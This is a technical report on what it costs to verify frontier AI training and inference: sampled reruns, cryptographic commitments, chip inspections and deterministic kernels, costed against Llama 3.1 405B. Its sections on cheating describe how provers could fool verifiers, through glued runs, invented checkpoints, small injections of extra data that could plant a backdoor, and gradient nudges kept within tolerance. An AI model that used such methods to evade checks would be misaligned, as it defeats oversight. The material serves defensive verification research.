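# The cost of verifying AI training and inference at frontier scale

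## What is being verified, and how is the cost counted?

Training a large language model uses thousands of specialised chips for months, and answering users' requests afterwards uses more. Almost all of this happens in private data centres, so a customer or rival government sees only the finished model or its output and has to trust the owner's account of how it was produced. Verification lets them check some of that account, but every known method requires extra resources.

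For inference, which means running a finished model, the claim to verify is that a specific model produced a specific output from a specific input. For training, the claim is that the run followed declared rules, such as using only a listed dataset or staying under some number of operations. The prover is the party that ran the computation and must show that it did so as claimed, and the verifier is the party that checks.

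There are ordinary commercial reasons to doubt both claims. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out that a provider can advertise one model and serve a smaller one, and that a company paid to adapt a model to a customer's data can skip part of the data. The customer would struggle to notice. The doubt is more serious between states, because a country that honours a limit on AI while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no limit. Current rules on training mostly rely on trust. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and developers report their own totals, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang note in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026).

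Even a perfect check of both claims would not reveal a second training run in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the job of verifying an agreement into four parts. One is checking how declared models and outputs were produced. The verifier must also test whether those models have the required properties, account for everything that known data centres do, and look for hidden ones.

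### What the chips compute

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, most of them arranged in large rectangular tables (matrices). Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training repeats a three-part step many times. In the forward pass, a batch of tokens goes through the model layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its input by weight matrices and applies some simple non-linear functions, and the model then outputs a probability for every possible next token. A number called the loss measures how far those predictions were from the real text. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change to each weight would change the loss. Finally, the optimiser update changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

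Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so step 500,000 depends on all the steps before it. Common optimisers also keep two running averages for every weight, so anyone repeating a run from the middle needs those averages as well as the weights.

Inference needs only the forward pass. The model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decoding). In decoding, each forward pass gives probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and that token becomes part of the input for the next pass. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 1,000 passes.

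Most of this computation is matrix multiplication. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast models can generate text, gives formulas for the operations in each layer of Meta's Llama 3 models. For the largest model's published layer sizes and a prompt of 8,192 tokens, non-matrix work comes to less than 0.2% of the operations, even with a generous allowance of ten operations per element for the non-matrix functions in those formulas. A method that checks matrix products with little compute therefore covers nearly all the arithmetic, though the remaining operations can be disproportionately hard to check.

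This also gives a simple way to count operations. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, because it needs one set of matrix products for the weights and another for the inputs to each layer. That makes about six operations per weight per token, and the optimiser adds too few to matter. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total is about 6ND, which *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, calls the standard approximation.

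### The reference run

This report makes percentages and multiples concrete by applying them to the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It is no longer a frontier model, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes its size, hardware and training recipe in detail that leading developers now rarely provide.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
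| Parameters | 405 billion | published |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | published |
| Operations | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion |
| Chips | up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s | published |
| Speed per chip | about 400 trillion operations a second | published; 41% of the chip's peak |
| Pure computing time | about 67 days | operations ÷ (chips × speed) |
| Training steps | about 1.15 million | derived below |
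| One copy of the weights | about 810 GB | two bytes per parameter |
| Cost | $60 million to $120 million | published estimates |

The batch size grew during training, so the steps have to be counted in three stages. The run began with 4 million tokens per step, went to 8 million after the first 252 million tokens, and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. That gives 63 steps at the first size, about 359,000 at the second and about 796,000 at the third, for a total of about 1.155 million. If "16M" means 2²⁴, the total is nearer 1.1 million, but the difference doesn't matter here. The total is consistent with the learning-rate schedule, which Meta set for 1.2 million steps. A full-size step takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or six seconds on the whole cluster.

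The real run took longer than 67 days because machines broke down. In one 54-day stretch, the Llama Team counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned. A verifier who wants a faithful record of such a run has to handle every restart. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues collect the published estimates of the run's cost and use a round figure of $100 million, so 1% of the cost is $1 million.

The largest runs of 2026 are more than ten times bigger than the reference run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ operations, according to Bhatia (2026), in *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, the Italian version of a New York Times article. That is about 26 times the reference run, and would take the same 16,384 chips nearly five years. The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, as the largest run in its records, and estimates that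 frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost of training has grown more slowly than the number of operations. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023.

But a model can be at the frontier without being that big. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer, according to the Chinese news report 凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That is at most 2.6 times the reference run. Because he said only "most", the largest Claude models could have used more, as a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out.

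Newer runs also differ in architecture and training method. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses every weight to process every token, and the reference run covers only pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use a fraction of their weights for each token, and developers now put much more effort into reinforcement learning after pre-training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose dense pre-training as their first target because it is the simplest case. Verification costs calculated for the reference run are therefore probably too low for newer runs.

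### Fixing the record

Most verification methods begin by having the prover commit to a fixed account of what it did. The basic tool for this is the hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any amount of data into 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

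Publishing a hash therefore ties the prover to the data behind it. A developer that posts the hash of its weights cannot later swap in other weights without being found out, and the hash alone reveals practically nothing about the weights. A hash published this way is called a commitment. The prover has to commit before learning which part the verifier will inspect, because otherwise it would only need to make that part correct.

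Checking a single hash of a huge dataset requires the whole dataset. A Merkle tree avoids this. The prover cuts the data into pieces, hashes each piece, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash, the root, remains. To show that a piece belongs to the dataset, the prover sends the piece and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. The reference run's training data, cut into sequences of 8,192 tokens, makes about 1.9 billion pieces and a tree of 31 levels. The verifier can therefore check any one sequence against a 32-byte root with about a kilobyte of hashes.

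The cost of a verification method is hard to interpret without its soundness error, which is the probability that a false claim passes. If a verifier fully checks a random 1% of the steps, a prover who forged a single step has a 99% chance of going undetected. Designers of cryptographic proofs choose the soundness error, and usually make it far smaller than one in a trillion.

Verification methods fall into four families. In re-execution, the verifier or someone it trusts runs part of the computation again and compares the results. With statistical fingerprints, the verifier compares compact traces of a model's outputs or internal values with what the declared model should produce, and accepts an answer that is very likely right but not certain. With attestation, the chip signs a statement about the software it ran, and the verifier must trust the chip and its maker. With a cryptographic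 proof, the prover produces a mathematical certificate that the computation was correct, and a zero-knowledge version reveals nothing else about the private inputs.

### What "cost" can mean

Overhead is what verification adds to the plain computation, given as a percentage when small and as a multiple when large. But people use the word for several quite different quantities.

The first cost is a slowdown of the original run. It is the most serious cost because it ties up the whole cluster. A 5% slowdown of the reference run would add more than three days on 16,384 chips, or about $5 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think developers could accept a single-digit percentage slowdown, but not a run that takes twice as long.

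Producing evidence afterwards takes separate computation, which can happen on other machines, days later, and only for the parts the verifier picks. Xia and colleagues report on VeriLoRA, a system that proves single steps of a light form of fine-tuning in which a small add-on changes and the large base model stays fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, one proof takes 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Commitment takes another 156 to 554 seconds. Some commitment work is one-off setup, since base weights that never change need only one commitment however many steps follow.

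The verifier can have far less work to do than the prover. Checking a cryptographic proof usually takes between milliseconds and seconds. With re-execution, the prover has little extra work, but whoever reruns a step needs suitable chips and about as much computing as the step originally took.

Too little memory can prevent a proof from completing, not just slow it down. Xia and colleagues found that one fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would not fit on a 40 GB graphics chip but completed on an 80 GB one. Storage and bandwidth needs depend on how much data the prover must keep and where it must send it. The reference run's storage system could sustain 2 TB a second, so saving a copy of the weights takes less than half a second. Sending the same copy to an outside verifier over a 10-gigabit line takes about 11 minutes.

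Confusing these costs produces large disagreements. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Their own estimate for a run like Llama 3.1 405B is an overhead of 2% to 10%. Part of the gap comes from a different design, which nobody has yet built at that scale. Their percentage also covers only the overhead on the training run. It excludes the cost of producing proofs when the verifier asks for them, and they plan to prove only a sample.

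Proving only a sample of the steps lowers the cost of verification. Suppose that proving a step costs 1,000 times as much as running it, and that the verifier asks for proofs of 0.001% of the steps. The added cost is 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, or 1% of the cost of the run. In the reference run, that is about $1 million to prove about 12 of the 1.15 million steps. If proving a step costs 500,000 times as much as running it, proving the same 12 steps costs about five times as much as the entire training run, and a budget of 1% pays for about a fortieth of the proof of one step.

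A sample of 12 steps takes little work to check, but it would miss a single forged step about 99,999 times in 100,000. If the prover had forged a tenth of the run, the same sample would detect it about seven times in ten. The smallest safe sample therefore depends on how much of the run a prover would have to forge in order to cheat.

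## What does it cost to rerun samples of a training run?

Rerunning 1% of a training run takes about 1% of the original run's compute. It is harder to work out how much assurance this gives the verifier, because a prover can sometimes hide a lot by forging only a small part of the record.

Checking training by repeating parts of it goes back to *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The method was meant for commercial disputes, to let the owner of a stolen model prove they had trained it, or a customer check training they had paid others to do. The prover saves intermediate copies of the weights and records which data went into each step, so the verifier can repeat any steps it chooses. The paper assumes an honest verifier and a cheat who wants to spend less on computing than real training would cost.

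Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to rules on AI, including agreements between states. A government that has secretly broken the rules is a much tougher opponent, because it has the true record of its run to work from and might pay twice the cost of training to avoid being caught. Shavit left a provably secure scheme as an open problem. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed one part of that problem, detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns, as a research challenge.

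### The procedure

The prover keeps a training transcript containing the code, settings, random seeds, training data in order of use, and a series of checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages, and the training between two consecutive checkpoints is called a segment. At first the verifier gets only hashes of the transcript, so the data and weights stay secret.

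An internally consistent transcript can still be fake. The prover could start the declared run from "random" weights that are already close to the finished model, or choose and order the data so that each update pushes the weights toward the values the prover wants. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) blocks both tricks by computing the random seed from a hash of the whole dataset and a short number that the prover picks. The seed then determines the initial weights and the data order. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different order, so the prover can't tailor the data to a training path it already knows. This only works if the data exist before training starts, so it does not cover reinforcement learning, where much of the data comes from the model's own attempts.

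The verifier draws segments at random only after it has the hashes, since a prover who knew the draw could fake every segment outside it. Neither side can be allowed to influence the draw. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which describes an auditing system for outsourced training, derives the draw from the prover's commitments combined with a public random number that becomes available only afterwards. Without that number, a prover could prepare thousands of slightly different commitments and submit one whose draw missed the forgery.

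Checking during the run is riskier than waiting until the end because, as *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, early checks show the prover how often the verifier checks and whether it favours certain parts of the run. If the verifier chooses which parts to check uniformly at random, the prover has no pattern of locations to learn.

The rerun takes place on a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides accept. In Shavit's design, the cluster has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The prover loads the real data and weights, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes. The cluster then starts from the earlier checkpoint of a sampled segment, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The verifier learns only whether the segment passed.

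The comparison needs some tolerance because rounding differences make even honest reruns produce slightly different weights. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the rerun and recorded weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accept if the ratio is small. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the tolerance should be above the error of an honest rerun and far below the distance between separate training runs with different randomness.

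### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the prover forged a share p of the steps and the verifier draws k steps at random. Each draw lands on an honest step with probability 1 − p, so all k draws miss the forgery with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table gives the chance that a cheat escapes. The last row uses the reference run's 1.155 million steps.

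| Share of steps forged | 100 draws | 300 draws | 3,200 draws | 4,605 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻¹⁴⁶ | about 10⁻²¹¹ |
| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | about 10⁻¹⁴ | about 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 4.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 73% | 63% |
| A single step | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

For small p, the verifier needs about 3/p draws for a 95% chance of detection and 4.6/p for a 99% chance. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to records of hashed traffic in and out of a data centre. They calculate that 3,200 draws detect 0.1% misreporting with about 96% probability. With 4,605 draws, the probability rises to 99%, and a prover who forged 1% of the records would escape detection about once in 10²⁰ attempts.

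The number of steps the verifier has to repeat does not depend on the length of the run, so the share repeated gets smaller as runs get longer. In the reference run, 3,200 steps are 0.28% of the total, or about $280,000 of computing, and 4,605 steps are 0.4%.

These prices assume that the cluster can start from any step, which requires the exact state just before it. If the developer saves a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, the reference run has about 1,155 segments, and the smallest unit anyone can rerun is a whole segment. A budget of 1% then covers 12 segments, instead of about 11,550 separate steps. If the prover confines its forgeries to 1% of the segments, a random sample of 12 includes a forged one only 11% of the time. The prover could save checkpoints more often, which takes more storage, or rebuild missing states on request, which takes more computing.

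### Cheats that random sampling misses

A cheating prover would confine the forgery to as few segments as possible, and one can be enough. Choi and colleagues describe a "glue-ing" attack in which the prover does two training runs, one that follows the rules and one that uses forbidden data to produce the model the prover wants. The prover then submits the beginning of the honest run followed by the end of the forbidden one, leaving out the part that used the forbidden data. Every segment is real training except the one at the join, where the weights jump from the first run to the second. A verifier who reruns a random 1% of the segments has a 1% chance of checking the join, and one who reruns 10% still has a 90% chance of missing it.

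The verifier therefore needs tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment. One test measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, since a join between two runs usually shows up as an abnormally large jump. The prover can disguise the jump by inventing intermediate checkpoints that lead gradually from one run to the other, so Choi and colleagues add a test based on their finding that a language model briefly overfits to text it has just trained on. Its loss on that text, relative to its loss on held-out text, is lowest at the checkpoint immediately afterwards, and the effect fades over later segments. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern because no training took place between them. After a join, the model also shows no remaining overfitting to the segments that supposedly came before.

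To run the test, the verifier feeds a small sample of each segment's data to the model at several neighbouring checkpoints. Choi and colleagues estimate that, for a 1% sample, their new tests cost 1.3% as much as the original training. For the reference run that is about $1.3 million, slightly more than it would cost to rerun 1% of the steps.

The main experiments used GPT-2 (124 million parameters), trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Other tests used published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The memory effect was clearer in larger models, which is encouraging for frontier use, but it weakened towards the end of training.

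The tests have a serious gap because they look for declared data that the model has not seen, and a verifier can't test for data it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues added text to a single segment, using 50% more from the same source in one case and 5% computer code in another. The memory test detected neither. The weights did move unusually far in those segments, and rerunning them confirmed the cheat. But a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape all of their tests, and that may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. A prover could also combine tricks, for example by leaving out some declared data to offset the extra movement.

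These limits matter less for a cap on computing than for a ban on training with a small set of dangerous documents. A prover would have to misreport most of the work to hide a tenfold overrun of the cap inside a declared run. The ban is much harder to check because a violation could fit into a few steps.

### How large must the trusted cluster be?

To keep pace with training, a trusted cluster that repeats a given share of the steps needs the same share of the training run's chips, if its chips are the same type and work equally efficiently. The figures below apply this to the reference run on 16,384 H100s.

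| Share rerun | Steps | H100s | Time per step | Computing cost | Forged share caught 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,155 | 17 | about 96 minutes | $100,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 11,550 | 164 | about 10 minutes | $1 million | 0.04% |
| 10% | 115,500 | 1,639 | about 1 minute | $10 million | 0.004% |

The last column assumes that the verifier can draw single steps, so it is the best case.

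The smallest of these clusters has 17 chips, too few to hold the model in memory. If each weight and each of its two running averages takes four bytes, the training state comes to about 4.9 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the state alone fills 61 chips, and the working data for each step needs more. Even at this 61-chip minimum, a cluster has enough computing power to rerun about 0.37% of the run, or some 4,300 steps, which would catch a 0.1% forgery almost 99% of the time.

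Running the memory tests on every segment at the same time would take roughly another 213 chips. Together with rerunning 1% of the steps, this would take fewer than 400 chips, a small fraction of the developer's own cluster. A run the size of GPT-6 Astra's has 26 times as many operations, so rerunning 1% of it in the same 67 days would take about 4,300 H100s. That would require a substantial data centre that both sides trust.

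Choi and colleagues also warn that a verifier might be unable to get suitable hardware if the prover trains on proprietary or very expensive machines. Shavit suggests that each type of training chip may need its own trusted cluster. Shavit expects the running costs to grow in proportion to the prover's total computing, and thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than 20%.

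### Sampling chips as well as steps

Shavit's scheme also samples known chips to detect undeclared runs on them, which checking transcripts cannot reveal. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory, at random times, and records a hash of the snapshot. Inspectors later examine randomly chosen chips. For every snapshot they find, the prover must produce a transcript that leads to it, which the trusted cluster then checks.

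The sampling formula is the same as before, except that p is now the chance that an inspected chip carries incriminating evidence. This p is the share of all chips that took part in the forbidden run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip saved at least one snapshot. If a chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the run lasts 30 days, the chance that it saved at least one is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.

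If the limit equals the size of the reference run and each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full efficiency, a prover would need at least 14,700 chips to reach the limit in 30 days. To catch the prover with 90% probability, inspectors would have to check about 190 chips a year if the prover owns 100,000, and about 20,000 a year if they have to search a worldwide stock of ten million. Snapshots from before the run reaches the limit don't prove a violation, so the 90% probability applies only to runs that reach twice the limit.

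Staffing the inspections would be affordable by the standards of arms control. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors could detect a training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The harder requirements are a complete register of who owns which chips, and logging software that a state with physical access to the chips cannot disable without leaving visible damage.

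### Who can do the rerunning?

Refereed delegation removes the need for a jointly trusted cluster by giving the same job to two or more competing trainers. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a version for machine learning in which the client can act as referee with very little computing power.

If the trainers report the same final hash, the client accepts the result. If not, the referee looks for the first step at which their runs differ. Each trainer sends hashes of a limited number of checkpoints spread across the run. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree, and both trainers rerun only the interval after it, recording more closely spaced checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, three rounds would narrow the reference run's 1.155 million steps to one or two. Each trainer repeats less than 1.1% of the run in total, or less than 6% with 20 checkpoints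 per round.

The search then continues inside the disputed step. The trainers send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ, and computes only that operation. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing and data transfer needed to repeat the whole step. The method works only if honest trainers get bit-exact results, which requires slower software.

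Verde requires at least one complete extra run instead of sampling, so it catches even a single forged step with certainty, provided that at least one trainer is honest. If all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong answer. For the reference run, an extra run would cost another $100 million, and the second trainer would also need the full code and data, which no developer would willingly give to a rival. It would be cheaper to rerun only sampled segments on a trusted cluster and use the dispute procedure only when the cluster and the prover disagree.

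Jin and colleagues address a different problem, in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a private model but never sees the weights. Their system, AFTUNE, reruns parts of the job inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the machine's owner can't look into or alter. These areas are too small for a large model, so AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The provider records and hashes what crosses the boundaries between blocks, and the customer picks which blocks to check.

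For Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, this slowed training by 11% to 28% and required 179 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training samples. Larger blocks reduced this overhead. The slowdown reached 36% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Because this slows the original run, even an 11% slowdown would add about $11 million to the cost of the reference run. The percentage slowdown fell as models got bigger, however, because hashing, the main cause, made up a smaller share of the work.

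Checking is slow as well. With the largest blocks, checking a single Qwen3-14B block took 122 seconds, while ordinary training on all 2,048 samples took 115 seconds. The checks can run in parallel and don't occupy the GPUs, but checking every block would take far more time than the training did. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking a 5% sample catches a provider who skipped half the steps 99.3% of the time. If the provider altered a tenth of the parameters at one step, checking half of the blocks detects the change only about half the time.

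A verifier who knows where a particular cheat must enter can catch it much more often by checking there. Poisoned training data, for example, has to come in through the first layers. If a provider has poisoned a tenth of the data, checking 10% of the input blocks catches it 97.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for checking a random 20% of all blocks. AFTUNE works even if the provider is dishonest, but only if the processor and its maker are trustworthy. That is a demanding assumption when the provider is a state and the processor sits in the state's own data centre.

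In OVIG, a committee reruns sampled intervals of the training job. OVIG relies on most committee members being honest and on the provider acting rationally in its financial interest, since the provider loses a deposit if any sampled interval fails. Su and colleagues modelled a fine-tuning job of a million steps that trains 24.9 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, with a committee of five. Auditing 5% of the job in intervals of 2,000 steps adds 14.3% to the computing cost, and auditing 1% adds 3.1%. The overhead exceeds the audited share because every committee member repeats the same work. With intervals of one step, a 5% audit multiplies the total cost by about 16, because the committee has to load and authenticate a new state for every step it checks.

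The deposit makes up for a low chance of detection. A 5% audit covers 25 of the job's 500 intervals, so a provider who forges one interval escapes detection 95% of the time. Allowing for occasional false alarms, the penalty has to be roughly 20 times what the provider saves and gains by cheating. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for their job, or $2,436 if the audit covers only 1%. A cloud company can easily pay that. It is much less clear what deposit would deter a government that expects a lasting military advantage, so an agreement between states would need a higher chance of detection.

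OVIG also introduces a stricter comparison. Proof-of-learning reduces the difference between two sets of weights to one distance, which can hide a large change in a few places. OVIG calculates the gradient (the direction in which training would move each weight next) for both the rerun weights and the recorded weights on the same batch of data, then checks how the differences between the two gradients are distributed. It rejects the interval if those differences exceed limits measured beforehand in honest runs on ten kinds of graphics chip.

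Su and colleagues tested this against a provider who nudges the gradients, as far as each check allows, so that the model gives chosen wrong answers. With the memory test as the only check, the attack succeeded in 86% of cases on the 4-billion-parameter model. With a single weight distance, it never succeeded when the verifier compared after every step, but it succeeded in 31% of cases with intervals of 400 steps and in every case with intervals of 2,000. Rounding differences build up over a longer rerun, so the verifier has to allow a wider tolerance, and the attacker's changes can fit within it. OVIG's check stopped the attack at every interval length. The comparison tests only the checks, not the full rival systems, and covers only intervals that the committee opened. The largest honest run that they compared with their limits trained about a billion parameters, a four-hundredth of the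 number in the reference run.

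## Why do identical runs differ, and what does it cost to make them match?

Honest reruns of a training segment end with slightly different weights because computers round the result of every addition, and graphics chips (GPUs) don't always add numbers in the same order. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

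Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that in floating-point numbers, the computer version of scientific notation, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The company also added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers. In a large model, every entry in the result of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products.

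### Where the order changes

A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the chip's cores (an H100 has 132). If there are too few tiles to keep the cores busy, the kernel can also split the long sum for each output entry into parts, compute the parts on different cores, and combine the results. Changing the tile size or the number of splits can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers.

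Software libraries choose these settings for speed, and the fastest choice depends on how many requests the server is handling together (the batch size). A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". A tiny rounding difference had changed which of two closely scored tokens the model chose, and that choice affected the rest of the answer.

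*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects in SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models. Changing only the server's load changed a model's final answer on 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. The paper also notes that the order of addition depends on how the software divides a text between prefill and decoding. This complicates verification because the quickest way to check an answer is to feed the prompt and the answer through the model together, which can round differently from generating the answer token by token.

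These differences are deterministic, since the same request gives the same bits every time on the same chip with the same software and batch size. True nondeterminism comes from atomic additions, which let many cores add to the same number in memory in whatever order they finish. That order depends on memory traffic, clock speed and temperature, so a prover can't reproduce it by recording the settings.

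Language models rarely need atomic additions in the forward pass. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested models from several families and found true nondeterminism only in certain kernels for models with weights compressed to integers. The backward pass is more of a problem, mainly because of attention, the operation that lets each token use information from other tokens in the text. Many cores calculate parts of the same gradient, and the fastest kernels let each core add its part as soon as it is ready. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, repeated identical backward passes and found that gradients differed by up to about 0.0005. In mixture-of-experts models, several chips can also write to the same buffer at once during the backward pass, which is a further source of nondeterminism described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical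 report on a Chinese model family.

Chips also have to add their partial results over the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that these additions were repeatable between two servers at every data size they tested. Inside one server, the fast method stopped being repeatable once the data exceeded 128 MB.

Finally, the chip itself fixes part of the order in which numbers are added. The matrix units of an A100, Nvidia's generation before the H100, add eight products at a time to a running total, and other generations group the products differently. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which describes a commercial service for verifiable inference, compared 10,000 runs on two H100 machines and found every bit identical, but no run matched between an A100 and an H100. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, though, and Cankaya got identical results on two versions of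 the H100 and on its successor, the H200.

The main problem in inference is therefore that the batch size keeps changing, since inference seldom uses atomic additions. In training, the batch size is known at every step, but the fastest backward pass can give different results on identical inputs.

### The price for inference

One remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's matrix-multiplication kernel was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. That figure covers only one operation, though it is sometimes cited as the slowdown for deterministic inference in general. The company also tested a whole server, which it had done little to optimize for speed. Generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62%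 longer.

SGLang's developers soon improved on this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster attention kernels, and a range of 24% to 55% across all three kernels and three text lengths. It still recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging.

Averages like these assume that every request needs the slower kernels. If only some do, they can slow down the rest. In one test in *LLM-42* (2026), adding a single deterministic request to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates text with ordinary kernels, recomputes the tokens of selected requests in a fixed order, and goes back to correct any that differ. That suits a service where few customers ask for determinism, but a verifier who picks requests at random afterwards needs all of them to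 be reproducible. When Xin and colleagues made every request deterministic, their version of LLM-42 took four to five times as long to answer as their own system, Detent.

The overheads reported in 2026 are much lower. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for all of DeepSeek-V4 and describes the overhead as minimal, but gives no percentage. During decoding, a single core normally handles the attention for a whole sequence, which leaves many cores idle when only a few sequences remain. To keep the overhead low, DeepSeek wrote another kernel that spreads each of those last sequences over several cores but adds the numbers in exactly the same order.

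Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results change mainly because the serving software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their method, Detent, fixes the choice of kernel in advance, after measuring which settings are fastest for the expected traffic. On four H100s, with a dense 70-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, the median time per token was 8% to 11% above normal on average, and 1% to 22% above normal in individual tests. When all 1,319 maths problems were sent at once, throughput fell by 5.5% to 6.6%, so a provider would need 6% to 7% more chips to do the same work.

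These results depend on traffic staying close to what the provider planned for. With settings tuned for short chats, the 30-billion-parameter model took up to four times as long on long documents as it did with settings tuned for those documents. The serving programs' built-in deterministic modes took 2.4 to 5.7 times as long as Detent on average, but this overstates the usual gap, because in some tests requests arrived faster than those modes could handle them. In two comparisons that kept each system within its capacity, the built-in modes took about twice as long as Detent.

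### The price for training

Most of the slowdown from deterministic training comes from the backward pass of attention. FlashAttention-3, a widely used set of attention kernels, has a deterministic mode that makes cores add their contributions in a fixed order. Cores that finish early have to wait, and Qiang and colleagues found that this reduced the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9%. Making the other operations deterministic slows training only a little. Training batches are usually large enough to keep every core busy without splitting sums, so the matrix multiplications can use a fixed order with almost no slowdown.

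Attention is only part of a training step, so the slowdown of a whole run is much smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s, with and without determinism:

| Length of each training text | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 tokens | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
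| 8,192 tokens | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

On the reference run, the smallest slowdown adds about a day and $1.6 million, and the largest adds five and a half days and $8.2 million. The higher figure applies to texts of 8,192 tokens, but it may be too high because attention's share of the work grows with the length of the text relative to the width of the model's layers, and the layers of Llama 3.1 405B are four times as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model.

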